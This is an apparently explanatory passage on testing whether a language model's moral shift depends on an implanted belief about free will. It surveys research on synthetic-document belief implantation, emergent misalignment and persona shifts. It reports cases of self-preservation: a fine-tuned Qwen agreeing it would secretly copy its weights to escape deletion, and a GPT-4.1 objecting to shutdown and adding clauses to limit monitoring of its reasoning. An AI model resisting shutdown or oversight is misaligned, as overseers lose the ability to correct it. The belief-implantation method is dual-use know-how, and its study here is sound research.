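# Retracting an implanted belief to test whether a language model's moral shift depends on it

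## What is the retraction test, and what does it try to tell apart?

The retraction test is an experiment to find out why a language model's moral answers changed after training. A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, and developers then train it further to answer questions as an assistant. More training can give the model a new belief, such as that nobody has free will. If its moral answers also change, an experimenter can remove the belief and see whether the answers change back.

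Suppose a research team trains a model on thousands of documents that all treat it as settled fact that nobody could ever have acted differently than they did. This is a metaphysical belief, meaning a belief about what exists or what things fundamentally are (beliefs about the self, consciousness or an afterlife also count). Before the training, the model often agreed that a murderer deserves to suffer, even if the suffering would deter no one and protect no one. Philosophers call this the retributive view of punishment. After the training, the model agrees with this view less often, and the measured drop is a moral shift.

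An old argument leads from determinism to the rejection of retribution. People deserve to suffer for an act only if they could have acted otherwise, and if determinism is true, nobody could have, so nobody deserves to suffer. This argument does not weaken the case for deterring crime or locking up dangerous people. Compatibilists, who think that moral responsibility can coexist with determinism, reject the premise that people deserve to suffer only if they could have acted otherwise. So a model could accept every document in the training set and still endorse retribution without contradicting itself. If its support for retribution drops anyway, there are at least three possible explanations.

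### Three explanations for one shift

The obvious explanation for the moral shift is belief-mediated change, in which the model reasons from its new belief. When a user asks about the murderer, the model draws on the claim that he could not have acted otherwise and concludes that he does not deserve to suffer. This kind of change should be narrow, affecting answers about blame, desert and revenge while leaving answers about deterrence or promise-keeping mostly the same.

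A persona shift would produce the same drop in a different way. A persona is the character that a model presents, and a persona shift is a change in that character that alters many answers at once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes the underlying theory that a model learns to simulate many characters during its original training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. People who write that free will is an illusion may also tend to be lenient towards criminals. Training on their writing could then shift the model towards that kind of character, and the model would adopt their leniency along with their tone and politics, without inferring it from the claim about free will.

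There is decent evidence that documents can tie traits together in this way. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two otherwise unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. After training on the documents alone, the models showed both habits rarely or never. But when the researchers then trained a model only to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began urging users to let their friendships lapse, whereas a model that had never seen the documents did not. Across three characters and two models, the untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of responses.

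It can also be hard to tell a model's own belief from one that belongs to the character it is playing. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, an online research post, describes an experiment with documents saying that the model Qwen3 believes some claim although the claim is false. The model acted as though it held the belief only when its instructions named it as Qwen3. The documents for the free-will experiment should therefore say that nobody could have acted otherwise, and never that the assistant thinks so.

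The most dramatic suspected case of persona shift is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data produces broadly harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after they trained models to write insecure code and found that the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats that comparison as the control that defines the phenomenon. The comparison suggests that the model learns what sort of agent would write such code. Asking the model to describe itself is a poor way to check this, though. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some of these models describe themselves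 as misaligned, while others produce harmful outputs and still identify as aligned.

The moral shift may also be a symptom of general damage. Training may have degraded the dispositions behind the model's moral answers, lowering support for retribution as one effect among many, without the model drawing a conclusion or taking on a new character. Costa and Vicente offer a way to check for this by measuring the spread of answers as well as their direction. They had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, ten times per item. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code, which is harmless, still raised it to 48%. Across four model families, the repeatability of answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training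 on secure code. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning itself, so training on documents about free will could cause it too, even if their content is harmless.

Training a model on claims it does not accept can also damage it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on false versions of twelve recent news facts, none of them harmful in content. The more strongly the model's internal activity still favoured the true version afterwards, the more misaligned its answers to unrelated questions became (a correlation of 0.96 on one standard question set). For eleven of the twelve facts, documents describing a coherent world in which the false version was true did less harm than data built from an instruction to assert it. If this carries over to metaphysics, a large moral shift in a model that recites the doctrine while internally rating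 it false would be a reason to suspect damage. It is uncertain whether it does, because a news fact has a known true version, while the model's original training text contains conflicting views on free will.

The three explanations can also be true together, each accounting for part of the drop.

### The three stages and what each explanation predicts

The experimenter takes two readings at every stage, one of the belief and one of the moral answers.

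1. Measure. The untouched model answers questions about free will and about punishment, along with moral questions that have no link to free will.
2. Implant and measure. The experimenter trains the belief in and repeats all the questions.
3. Retract and measure. The experimenter removes the belief and repeats the questions once more. Retraction here means any later step meant to remove an implanted belief, whether by contradiction, debunking or further training.

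Suppose the model endorses retribution in 60 of 100 cases at the start and in 35 after the belief is implanted. At the third stage, when the belief has been retracted, the model again answers that people can act otherwise. The test then measures how often it endorses retribution in the same cases.

If the shift was belief-mediated, support should climb back towards 60 once the belief is retracted. If it was a persona shift, support should stay near 35 even though the model has dropped the doctrine, because the lenient character remains. That character's other marks, such as its tone and its opinions on unrelated subjects, should remain too. If the cause was general damage, support should not return in an orderly way. The answers should have become more extreme or less repeatable at the second stage, including on topics unrelated to free will, and there is no particular reason to expect further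 training to repair them when it could easily make them worse.

A real result would probably fall between 35 and 60, so the natural summary is a reversal fraction, the share of the implant's effect that disappears after retraction. But the belief reading has to be checked first, because if the model still denies free will at the third stage, the retraction has failed and the punishment figure is not evidence for or against any of the three explanations.

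Research on models' beliefs about themselves offers a good precedent for testing rival explanations by the different patterns they predict. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one underlying belief, for example that the speaker is incapable. They set out the possible results beforehand. Association with the wording alone would change other answers in no consistent direction, a generally gloomy or cheerful register would shift all negative or all positive beliefs together, and a real belief would shift answers in its own domain. In ten models, choices of the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points in areas that the training had not covered, and the pattern fitted the belief account better than gloom or cheer alone.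 Training on neutral replies to the same events did not reproduce it. The models also gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models built to show it. Wu and colleagues did not then remove the belief.

### How an experimenter implants a belief

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of, so that it predicts the new texts better. Many experimenters leave the original weights fixed and instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights often called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Wu and colleagues trained six adapters for each model, one per belief, and switched them on one at a time.

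Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which can be used for the free-will case without much trouble.

- The experimenter writes a summary of the claim, which researchers call a universe context: several paragraphs describing a world in which nobody could ever have acted otherwise, with background and supporting reasons.
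- From the summary come a handful of key facts. For each one, a second language model brainstorms kinds of document that might mention it (a neuroscience textbook, a newspaper column, a lecture transcript), turns each kind into specific ideas, writes several documents per idea, and then criticises and revises them.
- The experimenter fine-tunes the model on these documents as if they were ordinary training text. There is no user and no assistant in them, so the model never practises saying that free will is an illusion.
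- Last come the belief questions, which check whether the claim took hold.

Wang and colleagues typically used 40,000 documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, added an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. A model that mentions determinism whatever the topic will look as though its moral reasoning depends on that belief.

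The content of the documents needs even more care than their number. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which tests whether models seek reward, uses documents that describe what authorities reward but never how an AI model behaves, because a model could simply imitate behaviour it had read about. Documents about free will carry a similar risk, since essays that deny free will very often go on to recommend kinder prisons, and a machine-written corpus will do so too unless someone filters it. If even a modest share of the documents argue against retribution, the model may have learned the moral view directly, and the drop from 60 to 35 would not be evidence that it reasoned from metaphysics.

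### What "belief" means here

An implanted belief is a claim that a model asserts, defends and uses in reasoning after training. This definition describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. Wang and colleagues use a similarly loose definition, in which a model believes a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts. They acknowledge some uncertainty about whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense.

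The belief questions come in four forms, illustrated here with a doctrine about free will. The easiest is a multiple-choice question about the doctrine's details. Another offers only the doctrine and its denial as options. A third is open-ended, such as how a man came to decide to leave his job, and a second model judges which view the answer fits. The hardest gives the model full descriptions of a world where the doctrine is true and a world where it is false, and has it reason about which is more likely to be real.

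Different tests of whether a model holds an implanted belief can disagree. Wang and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, as it actually does. The model used the cube when solving a physics problem, but picked the correct law when shown both side by side. So whether the implant appeared to succeed depended on which test was used.

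A model can also affirm a claim when asked directly because it is playing along. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive instruction in the prompt was enough to make a model use a false fact in its work, though the model often abandoned the apparent belief when another model argued against it. They therefore look for three things: use of the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, resistance to challenge, and internal activity similar to that for facts the model really knows. They test the third with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether the model treats a statement as true.

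Even a broad set of tests leaves some doubt about whether a model holds an implanted belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted the belief that exploiting loopholes in a training task is acceptable. Their model endorsed it under direct questioning, in related tasks and in debate. Yet when they later trained the model to exploit such loopholes, it became broadly misaligned, as if the belief had not affected what it learned from that training. Any result about belief in the retraction test therefore depends on the measures used, and the experimenter has to use the same ones at all three stages.

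### The comparison with withdrawal designs

Behavioural researchers have long used a similar three-step logic with people and animals. In a withdrawal design, often written A-B-A, they observe a behaviour without treatment (A), introduce the treatment (B), and then withdraw it (A). For example, a teacher might record how often a child leaves his seat, start praising him for staying put, and later stop the praise. If the child leaves his seat less often while he is being praised and more often again after the praise stops, praise is a much better explanation than his growing older or the weather improving. The design suits treatments whose effect fades once they stop. It works badly when the subject has learned something permanently, because a child who has learned to read will still be able to read after the lessons end.

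A fine-tuned model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so a model trained to deny free will would still deny it a year later. Withdrawing the training documents doesn't remove the belief. The experimenter has to intervene again, which makes the final stage a second treatment, one that aims to return the model to its starting point but has side effects of its own.

A retraction is informative only if it targets the belief and leaves the rest of the training in place. If the belief sits in an adapter, switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly, so it also removes everything else the training did, including any new character and any damage. The moral answers then return to 60 whichever explanation is right. Unlike a child, a model can be copied, so an experimenter can save it at the second stage and try several different retractions from the same starting point.

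As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole sequence with a metaphysical belief. The closest work to the first two stages is a LessWrong post, *learning new facts can change llm behaviour*, whose author trained a model to believe that a research consortium had recognised advanced AI systems as moral persons, then compared its behaviour with that of the untrained model. The post does not include a retraction. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a student project by Le-Cascarino, did put a model through an insertion phase and then a reversal phase, but it measured the belief itself.

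## Have implanted beliefs changed models' moral answers?

Implanted beliefs have changed models' moral answers in several experiments, although none was designed to implant a belief about free will. Researchers have trained models to believe that some AI systems are moral persons, or that the model itself is conscious or worthless, and the models then gave different answers to questions outside the training data. How useful each result is for the retraction test depends on how far the new answers go beyond the belief itself. If a model is trained on thousands of documents saying that AI systems have moral claims on people, and then favors an AI in a dispute, it may only be repeating those documents. A model trained on documents that say only that nobody could have acted otherwise has to add a moral premise that the documents don't contain before it can reject retribution.

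### When the belief already contains the moral conclusion

The clearest case is an August 2026 experiment that taught a model that some AI systems are moral persons. Its author wrote a universe context set in 2027, in which a research consortium assesses fourteen advanced AI systems and concludes that eleven are persons. The text adds that the interests of those eleven create real claims on whoever deploys them. The author expanded it into 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on the whole set three times. The trained model's answers on Slocum and colleagues' belief tests mostly agreed with the consortium's conclusions.

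The first moral questions were all about one story, in which an AI agent siphons money from its user's bitcoin wallet and says it deserves the money because it had to write degrading clickbait without pay. Another model wrote ten questions about the story, each in five wordings. The untrained Qwen almost never sympathised more with the AI than with the human, while the trained one did so in 38% of its answers. Putting the universe context into the untrained model's prompt raised sympathy for the AI much more than training did.

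The author then had another language model, acting as an auditor, hold conversations of up to 30 turns with the trained and untrained versions in seven scenarios. The two versions differed greatly in an interview about AI welfare. The trained model called itself a moral person, and in one conversation it agreed that it would secretly copy its weights to another server to escape deletion, though it called disabling a shutdown illegitimate. It behaved much like the untrained model in five other scenarios, including a request to delete a long-running AI service that had said it wanted to go on existing, and a choice between helping a human and helping an AI with an equal need. The remaining scenario was uninformative because the trained model kept inventing tool calls (requests to outside software).

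The samples are small, with five conversations per scenario for the trained model and often only four for the untrained one, because some runs failed. The author ran out of time and money before auditing the prompted version. Some of the trained model's poor scores in the welfare interview also had little to do with morality, because the judge marked it down for fabrication when it insisted that the fictional consortium existed. The author also didn't train a comparison model on unrelated documents, so the effect of fine-tuning itself is unknown. This gap is serious given how much harmless training disturbed the questionnaire answers in Costa and Vicente's work.

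The model was also probably not reasoning carefully from what it had learned. The documents limited the verdict to eleven systems of 2027, which did not include Qwen3-32B, but the model applied it to itself. In ordinary conversation, the belief seemed to affect the model's answers only when cued. The trained Qwen did not object when a user proposed deleting an annoying language model. After the user added that it was a "long-horizon agent", a phrase from the documents, Qwen began to consider whether deleting it might be like ending a person's life.

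The documents already said that the interests of such systems count, so the rise in sympathy is unsurprising. It shows that a model can learn a moral claim from documents and apply it to a new story, but not that a model can infer a moral view from a claim about what exists.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a similar test with subjects that are morally loaded but more factual. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on questions directly about these subjects, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour in practical tasks did not. The researchers also trained models on conversations in which speakers expressed liberal or conservative views. That effect faded as the questions moved away from politics, but it still appeared in a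 practical task that measured gender bias.

This is a problem for the free-will experiment, because documents that stick to metaphysics are the best way to keep moral advice out of the training data but may produce a moral shift too small to study. Conversations in which someone voices the belief would probably affect behaviour more, but they would also teach the model how such a person talks.

### Models that say they are conscious

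A model's belief that it is conscious is further from a moral conclusion. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious, on 600 short answers in which it says that it is conscious and has feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences not mentioned in those answers.

The largest changes were in answers about self-preservation, autonomy and privacy of thought. The model's answers included objections to shutdown, to the deletion of its weights and to changes in its character. They also expressed a desire for more independence, a dislike of people monitoring its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and the view that it deserved moral consideration. Its answers about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and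 about wanting a body did not clearly change.

Some of this carried over into the model's actions. When a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It did so openly, and only when the colleague had invited its suggestions. Chua and colleagues never saw it sabotage a task, and it kept helping with work that it said conflicted with its preferences.

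They also trained comparison models. One learned to deny being conscious, in answers of the same short format. Another learned to say that it was running on a toaster, which is at least as strange a claim for GPT-4.1 to make. Its behaviour did not differ significantly from the untrained model's, so an odd self-description is not enough to produce the new preferences. A third model, trained to claim that it was a conscious human, behaved somewhat differently from the one trained to claim that it was a conscious AI. This is some evidence against the idea that the training just made GPT-4.1 imitate people, who also value their survival and privacy.

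Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 moved in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less far. One commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* pointed out that in the longer conversations, apart from the topic of being lied to during tests, DeepSeek showed roughly no effect on most topics related to safety research, such as monitoring its reasoning. The same commenter doubted the published error bars, which seemed to rest on only six observations. The pattern in GPT-4.1 is fairly convincing, but other models may not respond in the same way.

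The belief does not strictly contain the moral conclusion here, because a being could be conscious and not mind ceasing to exist. The researchers also took care to keep the conclusion out of the training answers. One of them warned that an answer such as "I feel angry when I am shut down" would tell the model what to prefer and defeat the purpose of the experiment. But the missing premise, that a being with feelings matters morally, is among the most widely accepted moral premises, and it would have appeared many times in the model's original training text.

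Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, were less strict about this because they were studying something else. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers over others, to make five small models express feelings and a sense of self. Their training questions included whether the model wanted to continue existing and whether it feared death. If these models express a wish to survive, it can't count as a consequence of believing that they have feelings, because they were trained on questions about it.

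However, the control that Ishikawa and colleagues used is worth copying. For each model, they trained a twin with the rewards reversed, so it became colder and more machine-like, and compared the two on standard tests. They assumed training would do about the same general damage to both versions, so the damage would cancel out in the comparison. The remaining differences were mostly small. In all five cases, the model that expressed feelings scored lower than its twin on a test of truthfulness, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

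In the free-will experiment, the twin would be a model trained on the same number of documents, but ones that treat it as settled that people could have acted otherwise. If support for retribution fell in both models, beliefs about free will would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### A changed value, or an old value applied to a new fact?

A model can change its moral answers without changing its values. Suppose a man believes that it is wrong to hurt anything that feels pain, and that lobsters feel none. If he learns that lobsters do feel pain and stops boiling them alive, he is applying the same principle to one more animal. Likewise, a model that starts to weigh an AI's interests against a human's may have come to care more about machines, or it may have cared about persons all along and now believe that some machines are persons.

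One commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* found an easy way to tell these apart. The commenter asked GPT-4.1, with no fine-tuning, to imagine a new type of AI that was definitely conscious and to rate various treatments of it from −5 (bad) to +5 (good). The model gave −5 to using the AI purely as a tool, −4 to permanently deleting its weights, −4 to shutting it down to free up computing power, −2 to monitoring its chain of thought, 0 to red-teaming it, and +5 to granting it moral consideration.

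Across the 20 topics, these ratings correlated at 0.77 with the preferences that Chua and colleagues measured in the fine-tuned model. The commenter's explanation was that GPT-4.1 already had views about how people should treat a conscious AI, and that fine-tuning led to the new preferences by adding the claim that GPT-4.1 was one.

The commenter readily admitted that this was one answer to one prompt, but it makes I-am-conscious training look much less mysterious. A correlation of 0.77 also leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. One of the researchers replied that different models end up with different preferences, and that GPT-4.1 could have turned into a conscious AI that was hostile to humans, since its training text must contain plenty of those. The commenter thought it became friendly because it was still ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's preferences, and merely believed in addition that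 it was conscious. The researcher was more inclined to think that training had selected one character from several possible ones. In effect, they disagreed about whether the change was belief-mediated or a persona shift.

The same kind of question would work for free will, and an experimenter should ask it before implanting any belief. Suppose again that the unmodified model endorses retribution in 60 of 100 cases. The experimenter presents the same cases but stipulates that nobody in this world could have acted otherwise.

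- If the model now endorses retribution in about 35 cases, it already holds that desert requires the ability to do otherwise. A drop to 35 after training is then what one would expect from an unchanged value and a new belief.
- If it still endorses retribution in about 60 cases, its existing view is closer to compatibilism. A drop to 35 after training can't then come from applying that view to a new fact, so training must have changed something else, perhaps the value itself or the model's character.

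The experimenter should repeat the stipulated version after training, along with its opposite, in which people could have acted otherwise. If only the belief has changed, the answers to both should be the same as before training. If support for retribution has fallen even in the version where people have free will, the model has probably become more lenient in general. The test is not conclusive, because a model might treat a stipulation as a philosophy exercise and answer differently when a user asks about a real murderer.

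In both the consciousness and personhood experiments, a prompt changed the answers more than fine-tuning did. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only draw on moral views and characters the model already has. The result is therefore consistent with the model applying its old values to new facts. It is also consistent with role-play, and in the consciousness experiment the prompt explicitly instructed GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious.

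One of the researchers later collected GPT-4.1's own answers under a role-play prompt and trained the model on those instead of the original short ones, and its preferences shifted more. The researcher suspected this was because the model's own answers were longer and mentioned consciousness more. If so, the size of a moral shift depends partly on how often the training text mentions the belief, and two experiments that implant the same belief could get quite different results.

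### How far one belief can spread

The work of Wu and colleagues is also useful because their training replies express a belief such as "I am incapable" but almost never state it. For each belief, the researchers used 343 replies, each paired with an everyday situation and a question about the speaker's immediate thoughts. They tested the effect of this training with a questionnaire of 96 other situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The rises of 14 to 24 percentage points came from parts of the questionnaire that the training did not cover, such as what a person remembers, how they cope, and how they explain what happened.

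As a control, the researchers trained further adapters on neutral, emotionally flat replies to the same situations and checked whether these also moved the answers. The adapters have to be compared separately for each belief. The model picks one reply per item, so every gain for one belief is a loss for another, and the changes average to zero across all six beliefs. In each of the three models tested, the adapter trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral adapter did, in all 18 combinations of belief and training run.

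Neutral training by itself raised choices of the belief "I am worthy" by 14 to 24 points, and training on that belief added only another 5 to 17. Without the neutral adapters as a control, the researchers would have compared against the untrained model and credited the belief with a change that came mostly from training a model to reply calmly. An experiment on free will could go wrong in the same way if its documents are written in the measured tone of an academic essay, since a calmer model might also be less vengeful.

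The beliefs also affected behaviour. Models trained to believe that they were incapable answered "I don't know" more often, but not because they knew less. They chose that answer 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as their "capable" counterparts on questions that both got right without that option. Models trained to believe "I am worthless" mentioned their own needs less often. The models showed no broad misalignment and still refused at least 94% of harmful requests.

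Wu and colleagues then gave untrained models the belief in a prompt, ranging from a single sentence to a description of the character with up to 32 of the training examples. The most effective prompt shifted the same parts of the questionnaire by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model. Prompts also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. This shows that the effect doesn't require fine-tuning, but the character descriptions named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measures. When the researchers controlled for similarity of wording, the effect of the character descriptions almost disappeared, while the effect of training remained.

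"I am worthless" is already a value judgement, so it isn't surprising that a model which accepts it asks for less. "I am incapable" is closer to a factual claim, but it led to caution about trivia questions, which is hardly a moral matter. The experiment supports the more limited claim that a belief training only hints at can spread well beyond the training data, in a direction researchers can predict.

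The trained models also may not have been applying the belief to each situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score in a neutral situation, only 6.1 points of Llama-3.1-8B's shift remained, and training on one belief no longer favoured that belief over the others. So the model had largely come to favour certain kinds of reply regardless of the situation, which seems more like a change in style than reasoning from the belief. The researchers did not test how the models responded to evidence against their new beliefs, so it's unknown how firmly the models would hold them.

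### When the new answers do not follow from the belief

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that claims of being conscious and belief in God increased together in three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, although claiming to be conscious gives no reason to believe in God. They did not train the models. Instead, they found a direction in the models' activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text) along which agreement with being conscious increases. They then added this direction to the activations while the model answered questions. The effect of this technique, called steering, ends as soon as the experimenter stops.

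Steering raised belief in God from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale. On life after death, where −1 means a firm no and +1 a firm yes, the average answer rose from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Across 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the models' answers became more like those of human respondents, with the largest improvement on questions about values. Steering also raised the answer to a survey question with some bearing on free will, about how much control people feel they have over their lives, from +0.10 to +0.46.

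For the result on values, Kim and colleagues measured how closely the spread of a model's answers matched the spread of human answers. A model can become more human-like on this measure by becoming harsher on some questions and more lenient on others, so we cannot infer a moral view from the result.

The scores for other minds are more suspicious. On a scale from 0 to 10, the steered models rated their own mind at 7.0, chatbots at 7.0, technological artefacts at 6.8, non-living or plant-like parts of nature at 7.0 and humans at 7.1. People who answered the same questions rated technology at 1.9. Learning only that it was conscious would not explain why a model rated machines of any kind about as highly as people. The steering seems to have made the models inclined to attribute minds to nearly everything, and belief in God and an afterlife may be part of the same tendency.

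The researchers also removed the direction in the activations that makes a model refuse harmful requests, without steering the model towards any claim about consciousness. The models' claims to be conscious, their religious belief and their tendency to see minds in other things still rose, by about half as much as under steering. The researchers suggest that safety training links these by teaching models to treat talk of minds as something like a harmful request, though they acknowledge that the causal pathway needs more work. Whatever the explanation, these models changed their answers about religion and values without anyone giving them an argument or a new fact.

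A persona can also change metaphysical beliefs, whereas the retraction test assumes that the belief comes first and the moral shift follows. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire with 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, morality and what reality consists of. A one-sentence prompt telling a model that it was a philosopher pushed it towards the view that reality is spiritual. Telling it that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes shifted more positions than any other role they tried, notably moral and social ones.

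They also tried a 171-word contemplative prompt built on four ideas: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (roughly, that the self is not separate from the world) and boundless care. It moved more than half of the positions. The models became more likely to endorse determinism and less likely to say that humans have an innate inclination to evil, and their safety scores improved. But the prompt included an instruction to show boundless care, so the models did not need to derive any kindness from metaphysics. The results therefore do not show that determinism makes models kinder.

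### The case of free will

The claim that nobody could have acted otherwise contains no moral terms, and people can draw opposite conclusions about retribution from it, depending on what they think makes someone deserve punishment. It is therefore a much better test of whether a moral shift depends on an implanted belief than the claim that AI systems are moral persons. However, implanting it may not produce a moral shift to test.

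Experiments that try to weaken people's belief in free will have not reliably changed their moral behavior or judgments. Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, reported that students cheated more on an arithmetic task after reading a passage arguing that free will is an illusion. Shariff and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, found that readers of a similar passage recommended shorter prison sentences. But the Open Science Collaboration did not find the effect when it repeated one of the cheating experiments for its large 2015 replication project. Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) had little success in five further attempts, and also found it hard to change belief in free will reliably. Genschow and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The manipulations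 weakened belief in free will by a small amount, 0.29 standard deviations on average. After correcting for small samples and publication bias, the researchers found little evidence that this changed anything else.

These experiments on people are only a rough guide to what a language model would do. The participants usually read a page or two, while a model can train on tens of thousands of documents and end up denying free will almost every time when asked. A belief that strong might reveal a moral effect too small to find in people.

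Models' original training text also includes reports of the human experiments, including a good deal of press coverage from before the failed replications. A model trained to deny free will might become more lenient, or more willing to cheat, because those reports describe people changing in these ways when they stop believing in it. An experimenter can check for this by including questions about cheating. Someone who rejects retribution because nobody could have acted otherwise has no new reason to cheat, so if the model's answers about retribution and cheating change together, it is probably imitating descriptions of such people in its training text.

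## What would a reversal, or its absence, show?

If the moral shift disappears along with the belief, that is evidence that the shift depended on the belief. The more likely the shift was to disappear anyway, the weaker this evidence is, and we can't determine that likelihood from the result alone.

### The reversal fraction

Write X for any score, with X0 for the untouched model, X1 for the model after implanting and X2 for the model after retraction. The reversal fraction is

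R = (X1 − X2) / (X1 − X0)

R is the amount of change that retraction undid, divided by the change that implanting produced. It is 1 if the score returns to its starting point and 0 if retraction does not change the score. It is greater than 1 if the score goes past its starting point, and negative if retraction pushes the score further away from it. The experimenter calculates R separately for the belief score, B, and the moral score, M.

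The numbers below are invented. The drop in support for retribution is slightly smaller than in the earlier example. The last two rows show two ways the same experiment could end.

| Score | Untouched | After implanting | After retraction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies free will (B) | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.94 |
| Endorses retribution (M), first ending | 60% | 40% | 57% | 0.85 |
| Endorses retribution (M), second ending | 60% | 40% | 41% | 0.05 |

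If the model reasons from its belief, the two fractions should be similar, as in the first ending, but they don't have to be close to 1. A retraction that removes half of the belief should restore about half of the lost support for retribution, if the belief's effect is roughly proportional to its strength.

If the moral shift is a persona shift, retraction should reverse the belief but leave the moral answers changed. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as such a shift, a coherent and persistent change in a model's character that keeps influencing its answers when the task or prompt changes.

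### Four possible outcomes

If the retraction removes both the belief and the moral shift, the model may have been reasoning from the belief. The same result would occur if the retraction had removed a lenient character along with the belief.

If the moral shift remains after the belief is removed, the shift probably no longer depends on the belief. This fits a persona shift, or general damage if the model's answers have also become erratic. The belief may still have caused the shift originally, because a conclusion can persist after the premise that led to it is gone.

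If denial of free will stays at 80% and support for retribution stays at 41%, the retraction has failed. Every explanation predicts this result, so it isn't evidence for one over another.

The last combination, in which the belief stays and the shift goes, is informative, though it may look like another failed retraction. If 80% of the model's answers still deny free will while support for retribution is back at 57%, something other than the loss of the belief has changed its moral answers. The retraction documents may have defended punishment, or further training may have moved the model back towards its earlier answers. The model may also still assert the doctrine but no longer use it. Until the experimenter knows which of these happened, a full reversal produced by the same retraction method is weak evidence for mediation.

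### How much a reversal is worth

Suppose an experimenter thinks that mediation and a persona shift are equally likely, and sets other explanations aside. She expects a reversal of the moral shift with probability 0.8 if the model reasons from its belief, and with probability 0.1 if its character has changed. These probabilities are invented too. By Bayes' rule, a reversal raises the probability of mediation to

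0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89

But if a persona shift would also reverse with probability 0.7, the probability of mediation rises only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.53

The reversal is equally complete in both cases, but in the second it provides hardly any evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 8 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

The absence of a reversal is also stronger evidence if persona shifts rarely reverse. In that case it lowers the probability of mediation to 18%, because the chance of seeing no reversal is 0.2 under mediation and 0.9 under a persona shift. If persona shifts usually reverse, the 0.9 becomes 0.3, and the probability of mediation falls only to 40%.

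A figure as high as 0.7 is plausible, since further training does weaken some persona-level changes. But some of these reversals may be only apparent. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless fine-tuning hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment still appeared on prompts resembling the original training data. Some of the punishment questions should therefore resemble the free-will documents in wording and format.

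The experimenter should write down both probabilities before seeing the result, taking the retraction method into account. A few documents that only dispute determinism are less likely to dislodge a character than a long course of ordinary assistant training.

### Belief as a link in a causal chain

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to study how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the treatment is training on the free-will documents, the mediator is the belief, and the outcome is support for retribution.

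Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, split the total effect into an indirect effect, which runs through the mediator, and a direct effect. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays fixed and the mediator changes from the value it would have without the treatment to the value it would have with it. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and the mediator stays fixed.

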